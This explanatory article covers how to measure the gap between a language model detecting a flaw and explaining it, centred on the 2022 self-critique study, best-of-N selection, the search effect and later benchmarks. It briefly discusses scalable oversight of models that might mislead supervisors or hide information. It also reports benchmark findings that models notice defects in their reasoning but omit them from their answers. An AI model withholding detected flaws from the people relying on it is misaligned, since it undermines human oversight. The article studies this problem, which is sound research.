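# How to measure the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it in language models

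## What the gap is and why it is hard to measure

The discrimination–critique gap is the difference between how well a language model can detect a flaw in an answer and how well it can explain that flaw to a person. The idea comes from 2022 research at OpenAI, which includes an example with nearly all the parts a study of the gap needs.

In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the task is to summarise the setting of a story. The narrator describes a very quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, and the story closes with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", the default character in the video game Minecraft. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and calls the king good and active, but doesn't mention the game. The paper attaches four more items to this answer. The yes/no judgement on whether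 the answer contains a flaw is "yes". The critique says that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The label for whether the critique is helpful is also "yes". The refinement adds "in the video game Minecraft" after "medieval kingdom" and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged.

A model could correctly judge that a summary has a flaw and still fail to explain it. It might put a high probability on "yes" when asked whether there is a flaw, but when a user asks what the flaw is, its critique might be that the summary is too short, even though the actual flaw involves Minecraft.

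### The six tasks and the sign of the gap

Saunders and colleagues trained their models on six main tasks, which differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | question | an answer |
| Detecting | question, answer | yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? |
| Critiquing | question, answer | a critique in ordinary language |
| Judging helpfulness | question, answer, critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
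| Conditional refinement | question, answer, critique | a new answer that addresses the critique |
| Direct refinement | question, answer | a new answer that improves on the old one |

Detecting and critiquing take the same input, so any difference in performance between them must come from the required output. The team also trained a single model on all the tasks, which rules out the explanation that the detector had learned more than the critic. The baseline is direct refinement, in which the model improves the summary without seeing a critique. If the summary improves just as much this way, the critique contributed nothing.

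These are forced critiques, meaning the model must write one even when the answer is perfect. The detection task covers whether a critique was needed.

The 2022 paper abbreviates answer generation, discrimination (that is, detection) and critique as G, D and C, and defines an "XY gap" as the amount by which Y exceeds X. The CD gap is therefore

CD gap = D − C,

and it is positive when the model detects better than it explains. "Discrimination–critique gap" names the same quantity, although the words come in the opposite order to the letters.

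Saunders and colleagues expected C to be no greater than D, because a judgement can rest on reliable cues that are hard to put into words. They give the example of a person who can tell cats from dogs at a glance but could not easily explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog.

### Why the gap matters for oversight

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their outputs. This works badly when judging takes more time or skill than the person has, as with finding every bug in a large codebase. One remedy is to have a model write critiques to help the person judge, but someone who relies on them sees only the flaws the model describes. If the model's detection score indicates that an answer is bad but its critique only raises a minor point about style, the person will probably approve the answer.

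In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the work, the team wanted to know whether a model can produce a concrete critique that people understand whenever it correctly predicts that an answer is flawed. They thought this was especially important for supervising models that might try to mislead their supervisors or hide information.

One objection is that if the detector is the better judge, developers could train against its score and skip the written explanations. In an appendix they mark as highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues reply that developers would have little insight into how such a detector behaves on new kinds of task. They add that a detector that learned from people who missed certain flaws may come to favour misleading answers, and selecting answers by its score would then favour them too.

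They also give a case where critiques could do better than a detector. Suppose nobody knows about some common security hole. Human labellers won't mark code with that hole as flawed, so a detector trained on their labels will pass it. A critic might still point out the hole, and a programmer could then confirm it. The argument fails for any hole the model cannot explain.

A related problem is that models can identify a flaw while reasoning but leave it out of their response. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions with text and images that contained a deliberate defect, such as a picture that contradicts the text. It scored the reasoning and the final response separately for five reasoning models. The reasoning identified the defect in 47% of cases on average and the final response in 28%, and 46% of the defects found in the reasoning never reached the response. The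 models had already put these defects into words, so the result is not evidence that they could not articulate them, but a person who reads only the response still does not learn about them.

A model can also detect a flaw without ever mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from mistakes planted in their chain of reasoning and reached the right answer without mentioning an error. Any study that measures detection only from text will count such cases as failures to detect.

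### Three grades of articulation

A critique can state that something is wrong, where it is wrong, or what is wrong and why. For the Minecraft summary, these might be "this summary is inaccurate", "the description of the setting is wrong", and "the setting is a video game, and the summary leaves that out". Only the last makes a specific claim that a reader can check against the story. The first adds nothing to the yes/no judgement, and Saunders and colleagues told the people writing their example critiques to avoid remarks like "This answer could be better".

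*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scored all three grades on 2,999 solutions to school mathematics problems, 1,571 of them wrong. The model had to judge each solution, name the first wrong step and explain the error. GPT-4-Turbo, with no worked examples in its prompt, flagged 91.8% of the wrong solutions, located the first wrong step in 48.8% and explained the error correctly in 46.3%. An explanation earned credit only if the model had also found the right step, so the explanation rate could not exceed the location rate. Nearly all of the loss came between flagging a solution and locating the error, and when GPT-4-Turbo found the right step, it usually explained the error correctly.

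Those models are old now, and the gap can be much smaller in strong current ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review short modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and then audited the explanation behind every correct "buggy" verdict. The audit classified each explanation as grounded (naming the real defect), spurious (naming a nonexistent defect) or vague. Across all models, 94% of the correct verdicts had grounded explanations. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained 41%.

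It matters which grade of diagnosis a study scores, because some grades help more than others in fixing the answer. *MMErroR* (2026) tested this on 200 questions about images. Showing a model a flawed chain of reasoning barely helped it answer correctly, marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped most. *RefCritic* (2025) describes critic models that typically located an error without giving specific guidance on how to fix it, and revisions based on their feedback improved little. Location is still tempting to score because a program can compare a step number with a label, while scoring an explanation requires a reader.

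### Why the two scores cannot simply be subtracted

Detection yields one bit per answer, which anyone with a label can score. A critique is open text, so a person or model has to judge whether it is right, and that judge can be wrong. Fluency is not a reliable sign of correctness. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewing model that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem. It cited the nine-point circle, a real geometric concept, to argue that the number must be smaller, and the model under review changed its answer to 7. Human judges have trouble too. Saunders and colleagues had people compare critiques of summaries and found agreement of only around 75%. They warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

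Detection and explanation scores have different chance levels, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading even with a perfect judge of the critiques. Suppose half the answers in a test are flawed, and a model gets 80% of its yes/no judgements right and writes a correct critique for 60% of the flawed answers. Subtraction gives a gap of 20 points. But random guessing would get 50% of the judgements right, while a random critique would almost never be correct. The model's 80% is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score, which matches its 60% on critiques, so the gap is about zero after adjusting for chance.

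In Zeng and colleagues' results, Llama3-8B flagged 98.3% of the wrong solutions and explained the error in 15.0%, a gap of 83 points by subtraction, compared with 46 for GPT-4-Turbo. But Llama3-8B also flagged 97% of the correct solutions, so it could hardly tell the two kinds apart, and most of its gap reflects a tendency to answer "wrong".

The base rate is the share of flawed answers in the test set, here 52%. A rule that calls every solution wrong would be right 52% of the time, and Llama3-8B's rates work out to 53% accuracy. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that a method wrongly calls flawed. In Mahmud's study it ranged from 2% to 59%, while eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so the share of bugs caught would not have been enough to distinguish a very good reviewer from a nearly useless one.

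AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not depend on the share of answers that are flawed or on the cutoff score for calling an answer flawed. But it requires a graded score, such as the probability a model puts on "yes". A single written critique has no such score, so someone has to assign one before AUC can be used.

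Critiques can also raise false alarms, since a forced critique of a sound answer may persuade a rater that the answer is flawed. Saunders and colleagues count the inability to write convincing critiques of sound answers as part of what the CD gap should capture. A study that collects critiques only for flawed answers cannot measure this.

A model can also answer "yes" correctly without having found a flaw it could explain. Saunders and colleagues point out that a detector might recognise a contributor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have problems. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, guard against lucky guesses by scoring the stated reason. Their models checked answers that cited superseded technical standards, and a detection counted only if the model named the cited document and said the problem was that it had been replaced.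 This is a stricter test of whether the model identified the error, but it makes the detection score depend partly on explanation, so it can understate the gap between the two.

The choice of denominator can also hide a gap. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave models requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise, and scored the diagnosis only where the model had detected the fault. GPT-5.5 detected 59.6% of the faults and earned 92% of the available marks for diagnosing those. The diagnosis score excludes any fault that the model registered but did not show in its final response, because *RPCBench* counted such faults as undetected, so the score can suggest almost no gap even if there is one.

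One way to compare detection and explanation on a common scale is to use each for best-of-N selection, which means drawing N answers to a question and keeping the one that some score ranks highest. The score can come from the detector or from a person's judgment of how serious a flaw each critique reveals, and the measure for both is the quality of the answers kept. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap this way and found it positive for summaries and negative for addition problems. The gap can be negative, even though naming a flaw presumably requires detecting it, because a person or a program checks each critique before it counts. The model can therefore offer a guess it has little confidence in and have the checker discard it if it is wrong, while the detector's scores are used without such a check.

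## The original procedure: comparing both abilities by best-of-N selection

Saunders and colleagues compared detection and critique by using each for best-of-N selection. For their main results they set N to 2, so the model wrote two answers to each question and they used each method to choose one.

### How the procedure runs

The measurement has three quantities:

- G is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
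- D is the quality of the best of N answers according to the detector.
- C is the quality of the best of N answers according to critiques. The model writes one critique of each answer, and a person judges how severe a flaw it reveals.

Suppose the model has written two summaries of the Minecraft story's setting, and only one of them mentions the game. To get D, the model reads each summary separately and predicts whether it contains a flaw. Each summary's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the procedure keeps the summary with the lower score. To get C, the model writes one critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, counting an unhelpful critique as the least severe, and the procedure keeps the summary with the less severe critique. If the critique of the flawed summary complains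 only about its length, the person's choice is close to random. G is the average quality of the summaries before selection.

The GD gap, D − G, is how much the detector improves on picking an answer at random, and the GC gap, C − G, is how much critiques improve on it. The CD gap, D − C, is the GD gap minus the GC gap.

Saunders and colleagues expected D to be at least as high as G for many tasks, because recognising a wrong answer is usually easier than writing a good one. The size of the gap should depend on the task. One of their examples is a hash function, which turns any input into a short scrambled code. Checking a hash can take as much work as computing it, so there may be no gap. Finding an input that produces a given hash is very hard, but checking a proposed input is easy, so the gap for that task may be large. They thought the GC gap could be positive or negative. A person may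 know how to smile for a photograph without being able to explain why another smile looks fake, but criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story.

Since choosing at random gives G, the GD and GC gaps can be negative only if a selection rule does worse than chance. This could happen if the model had learned to write answers that exploit the detector's mistakes. The CD gap, however, can be negative even when the detector and the critic both work well.

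### Why selection and not accuracy

One reason to use selection is that a detector's accuracy depends on its threshold for calling an answer flawed. The detectors in the 2022 study all learned from the same dataset, but they judged answers from models of different quality. Labellers found fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries flawless, compared with more than 30% for the strongest. A detector with a threshold set for a high rate of flaws would flag too many sound answers from a stronger model, so its accuracy would fall even if it still ranked the answers correctly. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so the detector doesn't need to be recalibrated for each model.

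Best-of-N selection also prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognising hard questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard, and 90% of the answers to the hard questions are flawed, compared with 10% of the answers to the easy ones. A detector that ignored the answers and labelled them all flawed on hard questions and all sound on easy ones would be 90% accurate. In best-of-N selection, it would do no better than chance, because the competing answers all respond to the same question and would get equal scores.

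The same definition of D works for a preference model, which learns from people's choices between answers and gives each answer a score instead of replying "yes" or "no". Such models are common in training from human feedback. Saunders and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection previews that training, since it shows whether a score favours better answers without the need to train a model against it. The GC gap gives the same preview for a scheme in which people judge answers with the help of critiques.

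They describe their definition of C as convenient to measure but not necessarily canonical. It measures a critique only by its effect on a choice between answers. A critique that correctly explains a serious flaw scores no higher for being clear, and if both answers have equally severe flaws, excellent critiques of both don't change the choice.

### Three scales for the quality of an answer

The team measured the quality of the selected answers in three ways. Labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7, judged whether it was free of flaws, or compared it with another answer and said which was better. The flaw judgments give the share of answers without flaws, which is the same as accuracy on a task with exact right answers. The comparisons give a win rate, with a tie counting as half a win.

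If the comparison answer comes from the same model, G always has a win rate of 0.5, which makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. The highest possible win rate for D or C is

1 − 1/(2N),

or 0.75 for N = 2. To see why, suppose a perfect selector picks the best of N answers and its opponent is one of the same N answers, chosen at random. With probability 1/N the opponent is the selected answer itself, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the selected answer wins. The total is (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N), which simplifies to the formula above. Without ties, a selector that always agreed with the labellers would therefore score exactly 75% at N = 2.

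This ceiling depends on the opponent. If the opponent is a fresh answer outside the N, it is the best of all N + 1 answers with probability 1/(N + 1), so a perfect selector wins only N/(N + 1) of the time, or 0.67 for N = 2. A study should state which kind of opponent it used, because with N = 2 a win rate of 0.65 is near the ceiling against a fresh answer but well below it in the other design.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate follows directly from accuracy. Let ACC be the accuracy of the selected answers and ACC_G the accuracy of the generator, meaning the model's accuracy without selection. Then

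win rate = (1 + ACC − ACC_G)/2.

The share of wins minus the share of losses equals ACC − ACC_G, and counting each tie as half a win then gives the formula. On such tasks the win rate adds no information beyond accuracy, and every gap is half as large on the win-rate scale.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are sound, N is 2, and the two answers to a question are independent of each other. Both answers will be sound in 36% of pairs and both flawed in 16%. The remaining 48% are mixed pairs, with one sound answer and one flawed. Selection can change the result only in mixed pairs. Say the detector picks the sound answer in 80% of them and the critiques pick it in 70%. The accuracies of the selected answers are

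D = 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 0.744

C = 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.70 = 0.696

and the win rates are (1 + 0.744 − 0.6)/2 = 0.572 and (1 + 0.696 − 0.6)/2 = 0.548. The detector is ten points better at the one task that selection tests, but the CD gap is 4.8 points of accuracy, or 2.4 points of win rate.

A perfect selector would reach an accuracy of 0.84 and a win rate of 0.62 here. It cannot reach the win-rate ceiling of 0.75 because more than half of the pairs contain two answers of equal quality. On a right-or-wrong task with N = 2 and independent answers, no selector can achieve a win rate above 0.625.

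If p is the share of sound answers, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs are mixed, and the CD gap in accuracy is that fraction times the difference in skill. In the table, the skills stay at 80% and 70% and only p changes.

| Sound answers | Mixed pairs | CD gap in accuracy | CD gap in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 60% | 48% | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 80% | 32% | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
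| 95% | 9.5% | 0.95 points | 0.48 points |

The measured gap is four fifths smaller with the 95% generator than with the 60% one, although the detector and the critic are equally good in both cases. A stronger model normally produces sound answers more often, so researchers studying how the gap changes with model size can easily mistake this effect for progress in explaining flaws.

A fairer comparison is to report how often each method picks the sound answer in mixed pairs, which have one sound and one flawed answer, and how many such pairs there are. For a detector, this rate is the AUC computed only between answers to the same question. This approach needs more data when the generator is strong, because a generator with 95% accuracy would produce only about 95 mixed pairs from 1,000 questions.

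Counting the mixed pairs is also safer than calculating them from overall accuracy. If the model gets 90% of its answers right on half the questions and 30% on the other half, its overall accuracy is still 60%. But mixed pairs now make up 18% of the easier half and 42% of the harder half, an average of 30%. The same ten-point difference in skill then produces a gap of 3 points.

### What the 2022 models did

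Saunders and colleagues measured the gaps for five models of different strengths. One task was topic-based summarisation (summarising one aspect of a text), with people's judgments as the ground truth. The others were synthetic tasks, for which a program can check both answers and critiques: adding six-digit numbers (Addition), finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT), sorting words (Alphabetize) and answering reading-comprehension questions (RACE).

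The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where a model could not do the task at all. Both the detector and the critiques therefore helped identify the better answer. The CD gap was positive for summarisation and 3-SAT and negative for Addition and RACE. The paper's appendix also lists a negative gap for Alphabetize.

For summarisation, the CD gap stayed roughly constant as models grew. It may have shrunk on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on RACE, and the team saw no consistent trend overall. Critiques on RACE came close to the best result possible when selecting between two answers. The RACE models could usually identify the wrong answer when there was one, but had more trouble detecting whether there was one.

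OpenAI announced that its models were better at discriminating than at critiquing their own answers, and that the difference did not appear to shrink for larger models. This is accurate for summarisation, but it omits the tasks where critiquing came out ahead. The paper concludes that gaps depend on the task and that it is unclear whether developers can close the CD gap in general.

Even the flat trend for summarisation is hard to interpret. About 26% of independent pairs would contain one flawless and one flawed summary if 15% of summaries were flawless, and 42% would if 30% were flawless. The gap in the share of flawless summaries could therefore stay constant while the difference in skill between the detector and the critic shrinks. This matters less for the 1–7 ratings and the win rates, because people can often say which of two flawed summaries is better.

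People were also a poor source of truth for the summaries. In a separate experiment on longer passages, labellers working alone found flaws in 54% of the strongest model's answers, while those shown eight model-written critiques found flaws in 78%. If the people rating the selected summaries miss a flaw that a critique reveals, rejecting that summary lowers C even though the summary deserved rejection. D is less affected, because the detector learned from similar labellers and probably misses some of the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues warn that the problem is worst when labellers systematically miss the same flaws, because adding more labellers would not average out the error.

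These were 2022 models in the style of GPT-3 that learned the tasks from human examples, without reinforcement learning. The detector output its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. The sizes and signs of their gaps are evidence about the method, but a poor guide to the gaps a current model would have.

### The search effect

A person or program checks every critique that counts towards C, but nobody checks the detector's scores. Saunders and colleagues call the resulting advantage the search effect, and they suspect it explains the negative gaps on Addition, Alphabetize and RACE.

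A little algebra shows how much the check is worth. Take a task where a program checks critiques exactly, so that no critique of a sound answer ever passes. Let h be the share of flawed answers for which the model writes a valid critique. In a mixed pair, a valid critique immediately identifies the flawed answer, and without one the choice is a coin toss. The critiques therefore pick the sound answer with probability

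h + (1 − h)/2 = (1 + h)/2.

The critic in the worked example would need valid critiques for only 40% of flawed answers to pick the sound answer in 70% of mixed pairs. With valid critiques for 60%, it would match the detector's 80%, and above that the CD gap would be negative. The gap can therefore be negative even when a model fails to explain a third of the flaws in its answers.

Human checkers sometimes accept a bad critique of a sound answer. If this happens for a share f of sound answers, and all accepted critiques count equally, the probability becomes (1 + h − f)/2. For a critic that explains 60% of real flaws but also persuades the checker of a false flaw in 20% of sound answers, the probability is back to 70%. The procedure therefore penalises convincing critiques of sound answers.

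The detector has a smaller advantage of its own because it produces a graded score, which can almost always rank two answers. On the synthetic tasks, a critique was either valid or invalid, so C could not rank two answers that received the same verdict. For summaries, the team compared the severity of the flaws when both critiques were valid.

Addition suggests how the search effect might work. A critique there must name a wrong digit and give the correct one. A model that recomputes one digit and gets a different result may be unable to determine which of the two is right. Its score as a detector has to reflect that uncertainty, but as a critic it can propose the new digit and have the program check it.

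Saunders and colleagues expected the effect to be small for very large models, since checking a critique is much easier than finding one. They also argued that any remaining benefit is a real advantage of having a person involved. The person's check belongs in the measurement when a study asks how well a person could supervise a model with the help of its critiques, because the person will be there in practice. But a study of whether the model can explain what it has detected also needs to measure C without the check, which would otherwise inflate it.

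Removing the check would not guarantee a positive gap. Writing out a critique may help a model judge an answer, just as step-by-step reasoning helps it solve a problem. A critique also takes far more computation than a single "yes" or "no".

### Four variants of C

The appendix to the 2022 paper defines four variants that change the number of critiques or the amount of human involvement. Three use the model's helpfulness score, its estimated probability that a critique is valid and helpful.

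| Version | Critiques per answer | Who chooses among the critiques | What decides between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | no choice needed | a person's judgement of severity |
| C_m | 1 | no choice needed | the model's helpfulness score |
| C_8 | 8 | the model, by helpfulness score | a person's judgement of severity |
| C_h8 | 8 | a person, who sees all eight | the severity of the worst valid flaw |
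| C_m8 | 8 | the model, by helpfulness score | the model's helpfulness score |

C_m removes the search effect by having the model both write a critique and judge how helpful it is, so neither the critic nor the detector has an outside check. The answer whose critique gets the lower helpfulness score is kept. On summaries, C_m appeared to do about as well as C, so there is little sign that the human check inflated C on that task, though the results were noisy. The team expected C_m to fall below D on Addition, Alphabetize and RACE, which would have confirmed that the search effect explained the negative gaps. They did not run that test, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

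C_8 tests whether the model could have written a better critique. A single critique may be worse than the model could usually produce, in which case the measured gap partly reflects bad luck in sampling. C_8 outperformed C on summaries, so a CD gap based on one critique per answer overstates how hard it is to get an explanation out of the model.

In C_h8 the person sees all eight critiques and uses the most severe valid one. The difference between C_h8 and C_8 shows how much performance drops when the model chooses the critique itself. C_h8 did better, so the model must sometimes have written a useful critique but ranked a less useful one above it. C_h8 still seemed to fall short of D. This is the study's strongest evidence for a real gap on summaries, since the critic had eight attempts and a human checker while the detector had one unchecked judgement. Some of the detector's lead may come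 from cues such as writing style, which more critiques would not reveal.

C_m8 involves no people in the selection. The extra critiques seemed to help the larger models somewhat, but the results were noisy and the team did not consider the benefit clear.

C_m and C_m8 are imperfect substitutes for C because the helpfulness score estimates whether a critique is valid, not how much the flaw matters. One sample summary in the paper, of a speech by the US politician Mike Pompeo, misspells "principles" as "principals". A critique correcting the spelling received a helpfulness score of 0.73. In a summary about measures against the coronavirus, a critique pointing out that the source never said a Navy ship was moving people away from infection hotspots received 0.78. The scores are almost equal, although a factual error is a much better reason to reject a summary than a misspelling. A model trained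 to predict severity would match C more closely, but the team had not trained one.

The team also tried selecting from four and eight answers. With critiques, the best of four was consistently better than the best of two, but the best of eight was possibly worse than the best of four. With more answers, the model has more chances to produce a bad one whose flaw its critique misses, and selection then favours it. The CD gap therefore depends on N, and the maximum win rate also rises with N, from 0.75 at two answers to about 0.94 at eight, so gaps from studies with different values of N are not directly comparable. The gains from critiques did not appear to grow with model size, while those from the detector seemed to grow slightly.

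### A test on honest and misleading answers

One further experiment does not rely on raters to notice flaws. Saunders and colleagues had labellers write an honest answer to a question and then a misleading one with a serious, hard-to-find flaw, so the correct choice in each pair was known in advance. Because the same labeller wrote both answers, recognising the writer also helps the detector less, although deliberate deception may leave its own stylistic traces.

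The team used its largest model throughout. The detector scored both answers directly. In the critique route, the model wrote a number of critiques of each answer, kept the one with the highest helpfulness score and used that score to judge the answer. Repeating this with increasing numbers of critiques gives the C_m family of measures. The procedure resembles a simple form of debate, a proposed oversight method in which one model answers, another criticises and a judge decides.

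Sampling more critiques improved the critique route's accuracy, but it never matched the detector's and appeared to level off below it. If the only problem had been that good critiques were rare, more sampling should have closed the gap. The levelling off suggests another problem that more sampling could not fix.

That could be because the model cannot describe the hidden flaws, but it could equally be because the helpfulness score does not account for severity. An honest answer can have a small flaw that leads to a valid critique, and that critique may score as high as one exposing the deception. The team names this as a possible cause. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need people to check whether any of the critiques identified the planted flaw.

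They also caution against treating the result as conclusive about debate. The labels used to train the detector were probably noisy because labelers were sometimes careless, and a detector can average out that kind of noise given enough data. On harder tasks, people may make consistent errors, which the detector would learn, and critiques may then help more.

### Repetitions and relatives

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of G, D and C on models from 2025 or 2026. Saunders and colleagues warned that their setup might be difficult to replicate because it needed large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training. Later work has used parts of the procedure, sometimes under the same or similar names.

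OpenAI's follow-up, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on critiques. The team trained a critic based on GPT-4 using people's ratings of its critiques. Contractors inserted bugs into code, and the main measures were how often critiques caught those bugs and how highly contractors rated the critiques. The team also trained detectors to predict whether someone had tampered with the code. This gave them detection and critique results on the same kind of material, but they used the detectors to check that the bugs were not too easy to spot, not to measure the gap between the two abilities.

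*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the comparison between G and D to creative writing. A model writes N responses to a prompt and then selects the best one itself. The selected responses were better than single draws, and the advantage grew with both N and model size. This agrees with the positive GD gaps of 2022, but the experiment does not test whether the model can explain its choices.

*OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) comes closer to C_m, since a model critiques its own solutions to programming problems and the critiques determine which solution to submit. Among the solutions the model judged correct, the selection rule chose the one with the shortest critique reasoning. This worked considerably better than choosing among them at random. Critique length evidently helps predict whether the code is correct, but it is not an explanation that a person could check. A study that let critique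 length influence selection would credit the model with an ability to explain flaws that it had not shown.

Gaps with similar names can also measure different quantities. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines its gap as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among K attempts, minus the share for which the verifier selects a correct one. This is the distance between D and perfect selection, so a large value means that the verifier is poor, whereas a large GD gap means that the detector is useful. In the worked example, the GD gap is 14.4 points and the other gap is 0.84 − 0.744, or 9.6 points.

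*ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) adapts the discriminator–critique gap to test whether language models understand human values. The detection score is the model's accuracy at labelling whether a text expresses a given value, such as power. For the critique score, the model explains why the label fits, rewrites the text to express the opposite value and rebuts a different interpretation, and GPT-4o grades the results from 1 to 5. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores after rescaling.

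The absolute difference discards the sign, so a model that scores 0.9 on labelling and 0.6 on explanation gets the same result as one that scores 0.6 and 0.9, although only the first recognises more than it can explain. The model also receives the correct label before it writes its explanation, so it can justify a label it would not have chosen. The method does not use best-of-N selection, and its multiple-choice accuracy and average grade are comparable only in that both run from 0 to 1.

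Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most similar recent study, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They gave seven models pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and the other containing a planted error. Each model chose the better answer and gave a short reason. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked whether the reason identified the relevant error or only restated the choice. This resembles best-of-2 selection in which every pair has one correct and one flawed answer, so the share of correct answers cannot distort the comparison between models.

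Most models scored above 90% on most measures, which made them hard to compare. The team therefore also reported results on 245 harder items that at least one model had judged wrongly. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an adequate reason for 83.3% of its correct choices and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 44.4%, although the two were close in general capability. Models from 2025 could still choose correctly without identifying the error, and how often they did so varied widely even within one model family.

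These figures are not CD gaps, because the study checked reasons only where the choice was correct, which excludes every case where the model chose wrongly but might have written a useful critique. The study also never used the reasons alone to select an answer, so there is no C to subtract from D. In addition, the models saw both answers side by side, and comparing a sound answer with a flawed one can expose an error that is hard to notice in the flawed answer alone. To repeat the 2022 procedure, the study would need to have the model score and critique each answer separately, and have a checker who knew the planted error judge every critique, including those of the sound answers.

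## Choosing answers whose flaws are known

Scoring a critique requires knowing what is wrong with the answer, so a study of the gap starts with a set of answers and a trusted record of their flaws. That record can come from a program that computes it, from whoever planted the flaws, or from people who read the answers looking for flaws.

| Source of the truth | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
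| A program (an exact oracle) | Exact labels for answers and critiques, at almost no cost | Only narrow tasks allow it |
| Planted flaws | A record of what each flaw is and where it sits, in any kind of text | The flaws may be unlike the errors models really make |
| Natural flaws labelled by people | The kinds of flaws that matter in use | Slow, expensive labels that are sometimes wrong |

### Tasks with exact oracles

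Saunders and colleagues wrote programs to check both the answers and the critiques for their four synthetic tasks. Each task has a fixed form of critique.

| Task | What the model does | What a critique must state | Example of a valid critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | In 505579 + 900050 = 1505629, the sixth digit from the right should be 4 |
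| 3-SAT | Makes each variable true or false so that every clause of a formula holds | A clause that does not hold | "Not g, or f, or a" fails, because g is true and f and a are false |
| Alphabetize | Sorts a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | "Estimate" should come before "evolve" |
| RACE | Answers two multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it | The answer to question 2 should be A |

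The team chose tasks where a critique is easier to check than an answer. The program stands in for a person who can confirm a flaw once someone points it out but could not easily judge the whole answer. A critique would not save that person any work if it were as hard to check as the answer.

3-SAT fits this rule well, since confirming an answer means checking every clause, while confirming a critique means checking only one. Alphabetize is similar. For Addition, the checker also has to work out the carry from the digits to the right. RACE fits least well, because the checker still has to read the passage and answer one of the two questions.

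The tasks also had to be difficult but possible for most of the models, so the team adjusted settings such as the number of digits. This control is an advantage of synthetic tasks because it lets a researcher keep the share of wrong answers near half, which gives the most mixed pairs.

The form of the critique also determines how often a blind guess passes the check. If one of the two RACE answers is wrong, a critic that randomly picks a question and then one of the three other options is right one time in six. For a seven-digit sum with a single wrong digit, a random critique is right one time in 63. Guessing therefore helps much more on RACE, which may partly explain why critiques did so well there. A study can account for this by reporting how often random critiques pass.

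The main drawback of a task like sorting words is that people can already oversee a model doing it without help. Saunders and colleagues expected the gap to be harder to close on realistic tasks, and suggested moving to programming, mathematics, cryptic crosswords and questions about whole books, which still have fairly objective answers. But a method for checking answers can't always be used to check critiques. For example, a test suite can show that a program fails, but not whether a written explanation of the failure is correct.

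### Planting a flaw

For tasks without an oracle, a researcher can start from a sound answer and damage it. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before, for instance by reversing a comparison or misapplying a rule. The other steps stayed the same, so the flaw's position is known and the sound original differs only in that step.

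An edit meant to break an argument may fail to do so. As evidence that the edits worked, Mittal and Arike report that all three models they tested as judges caught 79.8% of them. The remaining fifth could be a mixture of subtle errors and harmless changes. A person should check these, because otherwise a judge that correctly passes a harmless change would be marked wrong.

Replacing a single step also makes it contradict the steps after it as well as those before it, because the later steps still follow from the original. An error that a model makes by itself usually carries through the rest of its working. A detector could learn to look for the contradiction with later steps, and would then do worse on natural errors.

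### Finding natural flaws

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, collected errors that models had made without being prompted to make them. They gathered 3,872 chains of reasoning from six models answering questions about audio clips, and 41% of the 23,497 steps were wrong. Two other models labelled every step. Where those two disagreed, human annotators reviewed the chain, and the team discarded it if three people could not agree on a label.

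Where the two models agreed fully, the team checked only a sample. Two people reviewed 200 of these chains and agreed with each other on over 95% of the error positions. This suggests that the cases were clear, but it doesn't show that the models' labels were right. Discarding disputed chains also probably removes some of the flaws that are hardest to explain.

Labelling natural errors also requires a rule for where a flaw begins and ends. If a model wrongly claims to hear a dog in an early step, then uses the dog to choose an answer in a later one, Zhao and colleagues count both steps as wrong. A later step that merely restates the position counts as correct. They also told the labelling models to excuse false remarks that the rest of the reasoning never used, so a critic that correctly pointed out such a remark would be wrong according to the labels.

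The natural mix of errors is also uneven. Mistakes about whether a sound was present made up 32% of the wrong steps, while mistakes about timing made up only 5%. A study comparing kinds of flaw would need to plant more of the rare ones.

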